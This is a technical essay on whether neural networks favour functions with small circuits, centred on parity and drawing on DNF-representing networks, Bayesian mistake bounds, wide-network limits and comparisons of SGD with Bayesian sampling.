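De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* that very wide random ReLU networks tend to compute functions whose output is hard to change. With 1,000 input bits, one typically has to flip at least about five well-chosen bits, or about a third of the bits if they are chosen at random, to reach an input with a different output. For a function picked uniformly at random, one well-chosen flip or two random flips are typically enough.

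Flipping any single bit changes parity, so De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a random network computing it is exponentially small in n, although a very short program computes it. This is a serious problem for the idea that random networks favour every function with a short program. It is weaker evidence against a circuit prior, which also makes parity exponentially unlikely because parity needs n − 1 gates. A better test would compare parity with a function that needs more gates but whose output changes less often when one bit is flipped, such as the majority of seven bits. If networks compute majority much more often than parity, as the theorem suggests but doesn't prove, then circuit size with XOR gates ranks these two functions in the wrong order.

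Counting random draws can't settle such questions, because a function with a probability well below 10^(−8) will probably not appear in 10^8 draws. If it does appear, its estimated probability will be far too high. Valle Pérez and his co-authors therefore left functions that appeared only once out of their plots of probability against complexity. If Zipf's law held at every rank, about five draws in six would produce functions with probabilities below 10^(−8), so the plots would leave out the functions that most draws produce.

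Seven-bit parity would be missing from the plots even if networks followed the simplicity-weighted circuit prior exactly. That prior gives parity a probability of roughly 10^(−17) if each of its 332,640 six-gate circuits is counted once. Both the prior and a bias against sensitive functions predict that parity will be absent from a sample of 10^8 or even 10^10 networks. With circuits counted the same way, most functions that need three or more gates would also be too rare to measure by sampling, which leaves only about 4,200 functions to compare.

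*Neural Redshift* (2024) notes that earlier work on random weights was also mostly limited to fully connected ReLU networks with binary inputs or outputs, and measured simplicity by compressibility. It finds a bias towards low-frequency functions in a wider set of architectures with random weights, which shows that the bias doesn't come from gradient descent. However, it doesn't measure how many gates these functions need.

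The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to study rare states of matter, can measure much smaller probabilities. It changes a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how common each kind of network is. It tends to reject moves towards common kinds, so it spends time on rare ones that independent draws would almost never find. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) applied it to image classifiers with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and grouped the networks by their accuracy on training and test images. For seven-bit functions, one could instead group networks by how many of the 128 rows agree with parity, then work up from 64 rows to all 128.

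## What does a network built to match logical formulas show?

Sampling random weights reveals almost nothing about functions as rare as seven-bit parity. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) instead designed a small artificial network in which every setting of the weights represents a logical formula. They can therefore calculate some functions' probabilities by hand and inspect the weights to see what the network has learned. The network favours functions that are simple by a measure other than circuit size, and the two measures differ most on parity.

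The formulas are in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Each is an OR of clauses, and each clause is an AND of literals, where a literal is an input bit or its negation. The length of a DNF is the number of literals in it, counting repeats. A function's DNF length is the length of the shortest DNF that computes it.

### From weights to clauses

The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden neuron represents a clause. The neuron's weight for an input bit is 1 if the clause requires that bit to be 1, −1 if it requires a 0, and 0 if it leaves the bit out. The neuron sums its weighted inputs and adds a constant, which is 1 minus the number of its weights that equal 1. The total is then 1 minus the number of the clause's requirements that the input fails to meet. ReLU replaces negative totals with 0, so the neuron outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.

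The output neuron adds up the hidden neurons' outputs and outputs 1 if the total is above zero, so it computes an OR. A weight of 0 can remove a hidden neuron from the sum, and one final setting can negate the result.

For example, the XOR of two bits is "x₁ and not x₂, or x₂ and not x₁". The first hidden neuron has weights 1 and −1, the second has −1 and 1, and the constant is 0 for both. They compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁):

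| x₁ | x₂ | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula has four literals, and the network has four non-zero weights in its first layer. These numbers always match because each non-zero weight puts one literal into one clause. A function's DNF length is therefore the fewest non-zero first-layer weights with which the network can compute it. Because of the final negation, a function and its negation count as equally long.

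Apart from the order of the neurons, each weight setting corresponds to exactly one formula. Different weight settings can still compute the same function, since adding a redundant clause changes the formula but not what it computes. One can build a network for any truth table by writing a clause for each row whose output is 1, or by writing a clause for each row whose output is 0 and negating the result. At least one of these methods needs no more than 2^(n−1) clauses. Mingard and colleagues used this construction in 2019 to prove that one hidden layer of 2^(n−1) neurons is enough to compute any function of n bits.

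### Parity has the longest formula

Every clause in a DNF for the parity of k bits must mention all k bits. If a clause left one out, flipping that bit in an input that makes the clause true would change the parity but leave the formula's output at 1. Each clause is therefore true for only one combination of the bits. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (2022) gives the same argument for CNF, an AND of ORs. Since 2^(k−1) combinations have an odd number of ones, the shortest DNF has 2^(k−1) clauses and k·2^(k−1) literals.

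| Bits in the parity | DNF length | XOR gates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 |
| 5 | 80 | 4 |
| 6 | 192 | 5 |
| 7 | 448 | 6 |

Seven-bit parity has a DNF length of 448, the maximum for any function of seven bits. Mingard finds that a function with a random truth table has a DNF length of only about 128, although nearly all such functions need more gates than parity does, and typically many more.

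### What the network computes with random weights

To estimate the initialisation prior for four input bits, Mingard drew 10^8 networks whose first-layer weights were each −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. All but 631 of the 65,536 functions appeared at least once. The constant functions were the most common, and functions with longer DNFs were generally rarer.

Four-bit parity was among the missing functions. The network has eight hidden neurons, and each can hold any of 3^4 = 81 patterns of weights. Parity needs eight different clauses, so each neuron must hold a different one. Of the 81^8 ways to assign patterns to the neurons, 8! do this, so the probability of getting parity is about 2 × 10^(−11).

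Mingard also derives how probabilities change as the number of inputs n grows. In the table, the network has a·2^(n−1) hidden neurons, where a ≥ 1, and c is a constant that differs from row to row.

| Functions | DNF length | Rough probability for large n |
|---|---|---|
| The two constants together | 0 | 1 − 2^(−c·a·(4/3)^n) |
| A function with t ones or t zeros, for small t | at most n·t | 2^(−c·a·t·(4/3)^n) |
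| Parity of k bits | k·2^(k−1) | 2^(−c·a·k·2^(n−1)) |

These formulas come from counting clauses. A random clause is true for a given input with probability about (2/3)^n, because each weight must either agree with the input bit or be 0. With a·2^(n−1) hidden neurons, each input makes about (a/2)·(4/3)^n clauses true on average. This number grows with n, so in a large network every input almost certainly makes at least one clause true, and the output is constant. To compute a function with t exceptions, the network must have no clause that is true for any of those t inputs. Parity is far more demanding, because every neuron with any non-zero weights must have one of the right patterns on all k bits. A random neuron has one with probability 2^(k−1)/3^k.

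The table also shows that DNF length is only a loose guide to probability. With seven inputs and 128 hidden neurons, "the first bit is 1" has a DNF length of 1, but its probability is below 10^(−60) because practically every hidden neuron must give the first bit the same non-zero weight. "All seven bits are 1" has a DNF length of 7 and a probability above 10^(−4). With the final negation, the network computes this function whenever every clause contains a negated bit and the clauses together cover the other 127 inputs. The perceptron reversed the order of a similar pair of functions, and here too the bias towards truth tables with few ones or few zeros is stronger than the bias towards short DNFs.

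The prior also depends on the width of the hidden layer. With four or five inputs, it roughly follows Zipf's law if there are 2^(n−1) hidden neurons. In wider networks, the constant functions take up too much of the prior for the law to hold. Mingard notes that ordinary networks on Boolean data don't depend on width in this way.

### Why weight decay favours short formulas

Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises large weights. Every non-zero weight in this network has size 1, so the penalty is proportional to the number of non-zero weights. Let N(θ) be that number for a weight setting θ, and let λ be the strength of the penalty.

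Mingard trained the network with the Metropolis algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a change to one weight. It always accepts a change that lowers the sum of the penalised error and the weight penalty, and sometimes accepts one that raises it. Under this rule, the algorithm in the long run visits each setting of the weights that fits the training set S with a frequency proportional to e^(−λN(θ)). The algorithm rarely visits settings that don't fit, because the error term is so heavily weighted.

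The probability of ending at a function f is the total over all the settings that compute it:

P_λ(f|S) ∝ Σ e^(−λN(θ)), summed over every θ that computes f.

Without weight decay, λ is 0 and every term equals 1, so the sum counts the settings and gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior P(f|S). With weight decay, the sum is that count multiplied by the average of e^(−λN(θ)) over the settings that compute f. None of these settings has fewer than K non-zero weights in the first layer, where K is the DNF length of f. Replacing the average with its value for K non-zero weights, and ignoring the much smaller second layer, gives

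P_λ(f|S) ≈ P(f|S) · e^(−λK) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Each extra literal in the shortest formula thus multiplies a function's posterior probability by e^(−λ).

This is a rough approximation, since most settings that compute f contain redundant clauses and have far more than K non-zero weights. The value e^(−λK) is an upper bound on the average it replaces.

### Training on seven bits

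The training experiments used seven input bits and 128 hidden neurons. Mingard trained on 16, 32, 64 or 96 randomly chosen rows of the truth table, tested on the remaining rows and averaged the results over ten choices of rows.

Without weight decay, the Metropolis algorithm eventually learned parities of up to four bits. On parities of six and seven bits it never did better than chance, however many rows it saw. Weight decay with λ = 0.01 improved the results for parities of up to four bits. The network learned one-bit parity perfectly from 64 rows, with far fewer non-zero weights than before. In one example with four-bit parity, test accuracy reached 89 per cent without weight decay and 100 per cent with it. The network trained with weight decay had found exactly the eight clauses of the shortest DNF.

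Mingard compared these results with an "oracle", an exhaustive search for the shortest DNF that fits the training rows. For parities of up to four bits, the Metropolis algorithm with weight decay did almost as well as the oracle. This suggests the algorithm was finding the shortest formula, although the network could represent much longer ones.

The approximate formula explains the direction of this effect but not its size. When λ is 0.01, e^(−λK) is 0.73 for four-bit parity and 0.011 for seven-bit parity, so the penalty for four-bit parity is slight. A penalty this weak should also remove few unnecessary weights. If the output neuron ignores a hidden neuron, that neuron's first-layer weights do not affect the function, and in the long run about 66.4 per cent of them would be non-zero, compared with 66.7 per cent without weight decay. Either the penalty in these runs was effectively stronger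 than the stated value, or the algorithm had not run long enough to reach its long-run frequencies.

A third method was a greedy search that Mingard describes as similar to SGD. At each step it tries every possible change to a single weight and picks one that gives the best accuracy on a batch of training rows. To imitate weight decay, it sometimes chooses the option with the fewest non-zero weights. Its learning curves resembled those of the Metropolis algorithm, and it also failed on large parities.

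### Why more data made seven-bit parity harder

For seven-bit parity, test accuracy got worse as the training set grew. Mingard explains this with a four-bit example. In the usual order, the truth table of four-bit parity is 0110 1001 1001 0110. If a learner sees only the first four rows, the shortest formula that fits is the XOR of the last two bits, which predicts 0110 for each of the other three blocks and gets four of the 12 unseen rows right. If the learner sees the first eight rows, the shortest formula that fits is the parity of the last three bits, which gets all eight unseen rows wrong.

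A learner that preferred small circuits would make the same mistakes, because these formulas also have the smallest circuits that fit the revealed rows. The example depends on revealing the rows in order, but the experiments revealed them at random.

With random rows, a preference for short clauses is enough to cause the problem. Dropping a literal from a full-length clause makes it also true for a neighbouring row, which differs from the first in one bit. In seven-bit parity, neighbouring rows always have opposite outputs. A clause that fits one training row can therefore drop a literal only if the neighbour is hidden, and the formula then gets the neighbour wrong. A hidden row has on average 0.9 neighbours among 16 training rows and 5.3 among 96, so with 96 rows more clauses can become shorter by covering it.

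Apart from seven-bit parity itself, every function that needs at most six gates differs from parity on at least 32 of the 128 rows. For example, leaving out a bit makes half the outputs wrong, and replacing one XOR gate in the parity circuit with an OR gate makes a quarter of them wrong. A training set of 64 random rows would almost certainly rule out all these alternatives. A learner that chose the smallest circuit that fits the training rows would then predict every hidden row correctly, but this network does no better than chance.

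The network is therefore a counterexample to the claim that all neural networks favour small circuits. It can compute seven-bit parity and has a strong simplicity bias, but the bias favours formulas that its neurons can express simply. A function with a short DNF also has a small circuit, since a DNF with K literals needs at most K − 1 two-input gates if negations aren't counted. This means success on such functions can't distinguish a preference for short DNFs from a preference for small circuits. Distinguishing them takes a function like parity, which has a small circuit but no short DNF.

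### How much depends on the design

Parity needs so many clauses partly because the network has only two layers of logic. If we split 100 bits into ten groups of ten, a three-layer circuit of AND and OR gates can compute their parity with about 11,000 gates, whereas a DNF needs 2^99 clauses. *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) shows that with d layers, the size needed for n bits grows roughly like 2^(n^(1/(d−1))). A deeper version of the network would therefore rank functions differently. But extra layers wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because Håstad's lower bound for parity applies at every fixed depth. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this bound.

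The restriction to AND clauses increases the network size needed for parity, even at depth two. The DNF for seven-bit parity has 64 clauses, while an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer needs only about 11 hidden neurons, according to a general result in Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*.

Ordinary networks may still learn clauses when clauses suit the target. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) used gradient descent to train networks with one hidden layer on Boolean formulas. They found groups of neurons that each computed an approximate AND of the same few inputs. A network trained on an AND of ORs also learned a code resembling a DNF. However, most of their targets were already DNFs, so these results don't show that gradient descent would favour a DNF over a smaller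 circuit.

Experiments on the discrete network can't settle that question because its weights have no gradients to follow. The greedy search tests the effect of each possible change directly, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once by small amounts. Mingard also trained ordinary two-layer ReLU networks of the same width with SGD. The only large difference was that they learned large parities more easily, which Mingard attributes to a slightly weaker simplicity bias. It could also be because ordinary neurons can compute parity more efficiently. Parity still isn't easy for such networks, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) finds that they need more training examples as the number of bits grows.

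## Does Bayesian learning with neural networks provably favour small circuits?

A Bayesian learner can learn the functions with small circuits if its prior gives them enough probability, even if the prior doesn't rank every function by circuit size. A short calculation shows how much probability is enough.

### How prior probability limits mistakes

Suppose a learner sees examples one at a time and predicts each output by assigning probabilities to the possible values. If it gave the correct output probability p, its log loss on that example is log2(1/p) bits. The loss is zero if it was certain of the correct output, and one bit if it gave both outputs equal probability.

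A Bayesian learner's probability for the first output, times its probability for the second given the first, and so on, equals P(S), the total prior probability of the functions that fit all the examples. The true function f is one of them, so P(S) is at least P(f). Therefore

total log loss = log2(1/P(S)) ≤ log2(1/P(f)).

The same number also limits how many wrong predictions the learner makes. Suppose the learner always predicts the output with more of the remaining prior probability behind it. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of that probability, so at most 2^(−k) is left after k mistakes. What is left always includes P(f), because f is never eliminated, so k is at most log2(1/P(f)).

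If all functions of four bits are equally likely, the limit is 16 mistakes in 16 rows, which guarantees nothing. The limit becomes useful when P(f) is much larger than under a uniform prior. Each of the 999 XOR gates in the circuit for 1,000-bit parity takes about 25.9 bits to describe, so under the simplicity-weighted circuit prior the learner makes at most about 26,000 mistakes, compared with 2^1000 under the uniform prior. Summing the prior probability of all the trees of 999 XOR gates, instead of counting just one, lowers the limit to about 15,400.

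Someone who already knew that the rule was the XOR of some subset of the bits could do much better. Each example would give them a linear equation modulo 2 in 1,000 unknowns, one per bit, each equal to 1 if the bit is in the subset and 0 otherwise. About 1,000 examples are therefore enough to find the subset, which Hänni calls "a simple linear algebra problem" in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* In Bayesian terms, this person's prior spreads probability over only 2^1000 functions, so the limit is 1,000 mistakes. Without that knowledge, the limit is about 25,000 higher because the prior also has to cover every other kind of circuit.

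These limits hold for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary chooses. They do not account for the amount of computation needed, which would be enormous for a learner that had to consider every circuit.

A network with continuous weights needs a slightly different version, because hardly any two weight settings give exactly the same output probabilities. In Goodfire's post, Lucius Bushnaq assumes that all weight settings within some large box are equally likely and picks a reference setting w*. Let C be log2 of the box's volume divided by the volume of the settings that match w*, where matching means that their log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε bits on every possible input. After m examples,

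total log loss ≤ C + mε + the total log loss of w* itself.

The proof keeps only the matching settings in the Bayesian average. They make up a fraction 2^(−C) of the prior, and each loses at most ε bits more per example than w*. If that fraction is 2^(−1000) and ε is 0.001, the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than w* over 100,000 examples. As before, the inputs need not come from any fixed distribution, so the bound still applies if the test inputs look nothing like the training inputs.

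Bushnaq's bound replaces probability with volume, but it doesn't identify which functions occupy a large volume. He leaves it as a conjecture that functions with short programs do, and this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. Connecting the bound to circuits requires a separate argument that small circuits have many implementations in weight space.

### Random networks that happen to fit the data

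In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) give such an argument for networks whose weights can take only a limited number of values. Their learner, "Guess and Check", draws random weights until the network fits every training example. A network called the teacher determines the correct outputs, and a larger network called the student learns them.

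They first prove that if the examples are independent random draws, then with probability at least 1 − δ the student's error rate on new inputs is below ε whenever the number of examples exceeds

(ln(1/P(f)) + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε,

where P(f) is the probability that a random student computes the teacher's function f. The reason is that a random student matches the teacher about once in 1/P(f) draws. The search will therefore usually stop within a list of roughly that length, which doesn't depend on the training data. A bad network on the list has to fit all the examples by luck, and the number of examples needed to rule this out grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. With the figure of 26,000 bits for 1,000-bit parity, an error rate of 1 per cent takes about 1.8 million random examples.

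To find P(f) for a network, suppose the student and the teacher each have one hidden layer, and each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, including zero. The student computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden neurons copy the teacher's and all the others have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons can then take any of the Q values, so many different weight settings compute the same function.

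We can apply this to 1,000-bit parity. A ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons can compute it using 1,024 possible weight values, or ten bits per weight. The student has to match about a million incoming weights, plus one outgoing weight for each of its own hidden neurons:

| Hidden neurons in the student | Total weights, roughly | Upper limit on log2(1/P(f)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10.0 million bits |
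| 100,000 | 100 million | 11.0 million bits |
| 10 million | 10 billion | 110 million bits |

The second row has a hundred times as many weights as the first, but its limit is only a tenth higher. In this sense, the number of examples depends mainly on the teacher. Still, 10 million bits is nearly 400 times the circuit prior's 26,000. A fully connected teacher has a weight for every possible connection, including the many that a circuit leaves out. These figures are upper limits, and the true values may be much lower, but the proof does not relate P(f) to the number of gates.

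In the last row, over 90 per cent of the bound comes from switching off neurons the student doesn't need. The guarantee therefore becomes useless as the student's width goes to infinity.

Later theorems relax some of the assumptions but keep this dependence on width. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) considers networks that exactly fit training sets with some wrong labels. Their overfitting is "tempered", meaning that learning the wrong labels makes their predictions worse but not useless. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, allow continuous weights in ReLU networks. If a teacher of width w and depth d fits n examples, a random student of width W and depth D that also fits them has an error of roughly w·d·W·D/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the student's width therefore still doubles the number of examples needed for the same guarantee.

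Greater width can worsen generalisation itself, not only what can be proved about it. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network in which the task is to recover a matrix as a product of others. They prove that Guess and Check generalises worse as the factors get wider, and better as their number grows.

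### Very wide networks can miss small circuits

What happens at very large width depends on how the prior scales the weights. Let N be the number of neurons in each hidden layer. In a random network, the output is a sum of N contributions of random sign from the last hidden layer, and this sum is typically about √N in size. The standard scaling divides it by √N, which keeps the output's typical size about the same at every width.

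Under this scaling, a very wide network can fit the training data with only a tiny change to each neuron, because N tiny changes add up. In this regime, called the kernel limit, the hidden layers therefore stay essentially as random as before, and only the way the output combines them depends on the labels. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves that the full Bayesian posterior, not just the prior, converges to that of a fixed statistical model called a Gaussian process.

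Hänni worked out what this model does with Boolean functions in *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the parity of a set of bits is just their product, and every Boolean function is a weighted sum of such parities. These weights are the function's Fourier coefficients. By his calculation, the learner chooses coefficients c_A, one for each set A of input bits, to minimise

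squared error on the examples + Σ r(|A|)·c_A²,

where the penalty r depends only on the number of bits in A. Hänni compares this to fitting a polynomial. He suggests that such a learner generalises poorly because it learns no intermediate variables. A circuit for the XOR of ten bits can compute the XOR of each pair and then combine the results, but hidden layers that don't respond to the labels have no way to develop those steps.

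Parities of ten bits out of 1,000 show how severe this limitation is. After m examples, the learner's average prediction is always a combination of m functions that depend on the training inputs but not on their labels. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 such parities, and any two are uncorrelated. A combination of m functions can therefore account for at most m/(2.6 × 10^23) of the variation in a typical one, so accounting for half of it takes more than 10^23 examples. Yet each parity needs only nine XOR gates, and a Bayesian learner with the circuit prior would make at most about 220 mistakes on any of them.

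Hänni warned that his calculation was loose and might be wrong. But Vaintrob and Hänni cite proofs that kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the details of his calculation. Bayesian learning with neural networks doesn't favour small circuits in general.

### The mean-field theorem

*A circuit prior in NN-bayes* announced a result for other scalings of the prior. It described a circuit prior for Bayesian networks with any number of surplus weights, "for certain scalings of the prior" and with other caveats. Vaintrob and Hänni's later paper proves a version for the mean-field scaling, which divides the output sum by N instead of √N, so a random network's output is close to zero. To produce outputs of ordinary size, a large share of the neurons must move together away from their random starting distribution, so the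 hidden layers have to change in response to the labels.

This makes every interesting function extremely improbable. The chance that a random network of width N computes f to within a mean squared error ε falls roughly as e^(−N·s), where

s(f, ε) = lim sup −(1/N)·ln P_N(error ≤ ε) as N → ∞.

Vaintrob and Hänni call s, the entropy of f per neuron, the reduced entropy. The total entropy is N·s. Arbitrary width is hard to deal with because the basic guarantee bounds the log loss using this total. The bound would double each time the width doubled, and at infinite width it would guarantee nothing.

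Their theorem shows that the cost per neuron is what matters. For a fixed depth and a family of functions, one for each number of inputs n, these four statements are equivalent:

- The infinitely wide Bayesian network learns the functions from a number of random examples polynomial in n.
- A Bayesian network of some polynomial width does so too.
- Some network of the same depth, with polynomial width and weights of polynomial size, computes the functions.
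- The reduced entropy s is polynomial in n.

"Learns" and "computes" here mean that the mean squared error over all inputs approaches zero as n grows. With outputs of +1 and −1, that also makes the share of wrong answers approach zero.

The proof relies on two constructions that change a network's width. The first, cloning, turns a small network into a wide one. The XOR network described earlier has two hidden neurons, one for each clause. In a layer of a million neurons, half can be noisy copies of the first and half noisy copies of the second, and their average gives nearly the same output. In a deeper network, each copy's incoming weights from a group of copies in the layer below must have roughly the right total, but the individual weights can otherwise vary freely. If a small network of width W with n inputs computes f, cloning it therefore fixes only about n + W + 1 quantities per neuron,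 however many copies there are.

Instead of cloning neurons, Buzaglo and colleagues switch off the surplus ones. With either method, the total cost grows with the width. Generalisation at infinite width therefore needs the second construction, subsampling, which turns a wide network into a small one by picking polynomially many of its neurons at random.

If the neurons were independent draws from a fixed distribution, this would work for the same reason that opinion polls do. But their distribution depends on the training data, which might in principle have left weak signals in very many directions. Vaintrob and Hänni show that when s is small, these weak signals barely affect the output. Each layer has only a few "active" directions that carry a substantial signal, and the sampled neurons preserve these. The proof replaces everything else with fresh random noise. The resulting small network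 agrees closely with the wide one on all 2^n inputs.

A wide network that fits the data therefore behaves almost exactly like some member of a limited set of small networks, and the set doesn't depend on the data. Polynomially many examples are enough to make training error a reliable guide to test error for every network in the set, so the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the wide network's width.

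The proof also shows the converse. If the learner succeeds with polynomially many examples, s must be polynomial, so some polynomial-size network computes the function. By the counting argument, nearly all functions require larger networks, so the learner can't learn them from polynomially many examples.

In *generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob gives an informal picture of the infinitely wide network in which each neuron has one of a finite number of "jobs". When the network learns a Boolean circuit, the jobs in a layer can correspond to the circuit's gates. A neuron whose job corresponds to a gate then reads from neurons whose jobs correspond to that gate's two inputs. The number of jobs depends on the task.

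### How close this comes to a circuit prior

Vaintrob and Hänni choose not to state the theorem as "learnable if and only if a small circuit exists", even though a polynomial-size network is roughly a polynomial-size circuit. One reason is that their reductions don't preserve the depth of circuits. The network's depth is also fixed while n grows. If a function has small circuits but they all get deeper as n grows, a network of fixed depth may need far more neurons to compute it, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

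The theorem is also coarse, since it would hold whether a function's penalty per neuron were proportional to its circuit size or to the cube of that size. The learner also differs slightly from the one in the basic guarantee, which rejects every network that makes an error on the training set. This learner instead gives each network a weight that falls exponentially with its training error.

The exponents in the polynomials grow with depth. Vaintrob thinks the bounds could be practical for two or three layers, but calls them "horrible bounds with only theoretical interest" for deep networks. He and Hänni hope to remove the dependence on depth for networks whose outputs are stable under small disturbances.

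The paper also does not cover every width. At the mean-field scaling, it covers polynomial width and the infinite limit, but the widths in between still require an assumption that Vaintrob and Hänni have not proved. The announcement's claim about arbitrary width fits better with stronger scalings, which penalise large weights more heavily. Under those scalings, learning in the infinite limit amounts to finding the network that does the task with the smallest weights. Vaintrob says that the result for those scalings covers every width above some polynomial, and that the proof will appear in a companion paper.

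The choice of scaling thus determines whether an extremely wide Bayesian network can learn the parity of ten unknown bits from a feasible number of examples. It is less clear which scaling best describes a network of ordinary size, especially one trained by gradient descent. Vaintrob speculates that when a network performs many tasks at once, the tasks compete for a limited total size of weights. Each small circuit in the network could then behave as if it had the mean-field scaling, even though the whole network has the standard scaling.

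## Does gradient descent find functions as often as Bayesian sampling would?

Theorems about Bayesian learning are relevant to ordinary training only if gradient descent finds functions about as often as Bayesian sampling would. The Bayesian probability of a function f given training data S, written P(f|S), depends on how much of the weight space computes f, whereas the probability that gradient descent finds f, written P_SGD(f|S), depends on how many random starting points lead to f.

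Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling could find the same function at very different rates. The argument for expecting similar rates is that some functions occupy regions of weight space many orders of magnitude larger than others, and a much larger region probably also has more starting points from which training leads into it. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, by Mingard and colleagues, compares this to RNA evolution, which tends to reach the shapes that random sequences produce most often.

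### Counting what trained networks learn

Nobody can list what a network does with every possible image, so Mingard and colleagues defined a function by the labels it gives to a small test set. With 100 test images and two possible labels, 2^100 functions, or about 10^30, fit the training data. They used four data sets:

| Data | Task | Network | Training examples | Test examples | Error after training |
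|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Is a handwritten digit odd or even? | Fully connected | 10,000 | 100 | 1.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Which of two groups does a garment belong to? | Fully connected or convolutional | 10,000 | 100 | 2.0–2.3% |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | LSTM, which reads text in sequence | 45,000 | 50 | 4.3% |
| Ionosphere | Does a radar signal show structure in the upper atmosphere? | Fully connected | 301 | 50 | 4.6% |

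To estimate P_SGD(f|S), they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks, each from fresh random weights. They stopped training each one as soon as it classified every training example correctly, then counted how often the networks predicted each set of test labels.

They estimated P(f|S) using the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network, because practically no random draw of weights would fit 10,000 training images. In this limit, the outputs of random networks on any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with correlations that can be calculated from the images. Standard formulas then give the distribution of outputs on the test images, given outputs close to +1 or −1 on the training images. They converted each sample from this distribution into a set of labels by changing positive outputs to 1 and the rest to 0.

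These formulas require a squared-error loss. Cross-entropy, a more common loss for classification, needed a further approximation that made the estimates of P(f|S) less accurate.

The most detailed comparison used MNIST and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, with a million samples from each method. The trained networks misclassified 1.88 per cent of the test images on average, and the Bayesian samples 1.61 per cent. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under either method, and a function's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

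This is close agreement, since the average probability of a function that fits is about 10^(−30). But the agreement may be less detailed than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that some images were much harder than others, and that errors on different images were roughly independent, so the probability of a set of labels is close to the product of the probabilities for each image. Ten difficult images can produce 1,024 sets of labels, so agreement on 913 functions could largely reflect agreement on how often networks misclassify each of about ten images.

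A tenfold discrepancy can also matter. In the four-bit example at the start, the intended rule was about a hundred times as probable under the circuit prior as under the uniform prior. A tenfold discrepancy would be half the gap between those two probabilities on a logarithmic scale.

No direct comparison of gradient descent and Bayesian sampling exists for functions that networks almost never learn. The Gaussian process gives extremely low probabilities to functions with many errors, but even a million training runs are too few to tell whether gradient descent does the same. Mingard and colleagues describe this part of the claim as a conjecture.

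### Why very wide networks should agree

Part of the agreement has a mathematical explanation. Suppose the hidden layers keep their random weights and training changes only the output layer. The output is then a weighted sum of fixed features, and the squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the weights. The training examples constrain the weights in only some directions. Gradient descent moves the weights only in those directions, so their components in the other directions keep their random starting values.

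If the starting weights are independent draws from the same bell curve, Bayesian conditioning has exactly the same effect as gradient descent, fixing the constrained directions and leaving the others random. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Matthews and others that linear models trained this way are exact samples from the posterior.

Very wide networks with the standard scaling behave much like this because their hidden layers barely change. In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard writes that the strong correlation requires the weights in all but the last layer to stay close to their starting values.

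The Bayesian learner in these experiments comes from the kernel limit and can't feasibly learn a ten-bit parity hidden among 1,000 bits. If gradient descent always matched that learner, it couldn't feasibly learn this parity either, even though the parity has a small circuit. The circuit-prior hypothesis therefore requires gradient descent to match some other Bayesian learner, such as one with the scalings that *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* describes.

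### The effects of optimiser settings and noisy labels

The Gaussian process has no batch size or learning rate, so it can't explain differences that these settings cause. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight. With cross-entropy loss, the average test error was 1.13 per cent at a batch size of 32, 2.20 per cent at 128 and 2.67 per cent at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 lowered the error to 2.14 per cent. With squared-error loss, larger batches generalised better than smaller ones.

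The probabilities with which Adam and three other variants of SGD found each function still correlated well with the Bayesian probabilities. Mingard and colleagues call the remaining differences second-order effects. That is reasonable when explaining why networks generalise at all, but changing the batch size alone more than doubled the error rate.

According to Mingard, training usually favours functions with high posterior probability more strongly than Bayesian sampling does. P_SGD(f|S) is roughly proportional to P(f|S) raised to a power a, where a is typically at least 1. If a is 1.2, for example, a function with ten times the posterior probability of another is about 16 times as probable after training.

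Noisy data weakened the agreement much more. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the MNIST training labels, the trained networks averaged 13.4 per cent error on 50 test images, compared with 5.8 per cent for the Bayesian samples. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3 per cent of the probability under training, so training usually ended at functions that Bayesian sampling did not find.

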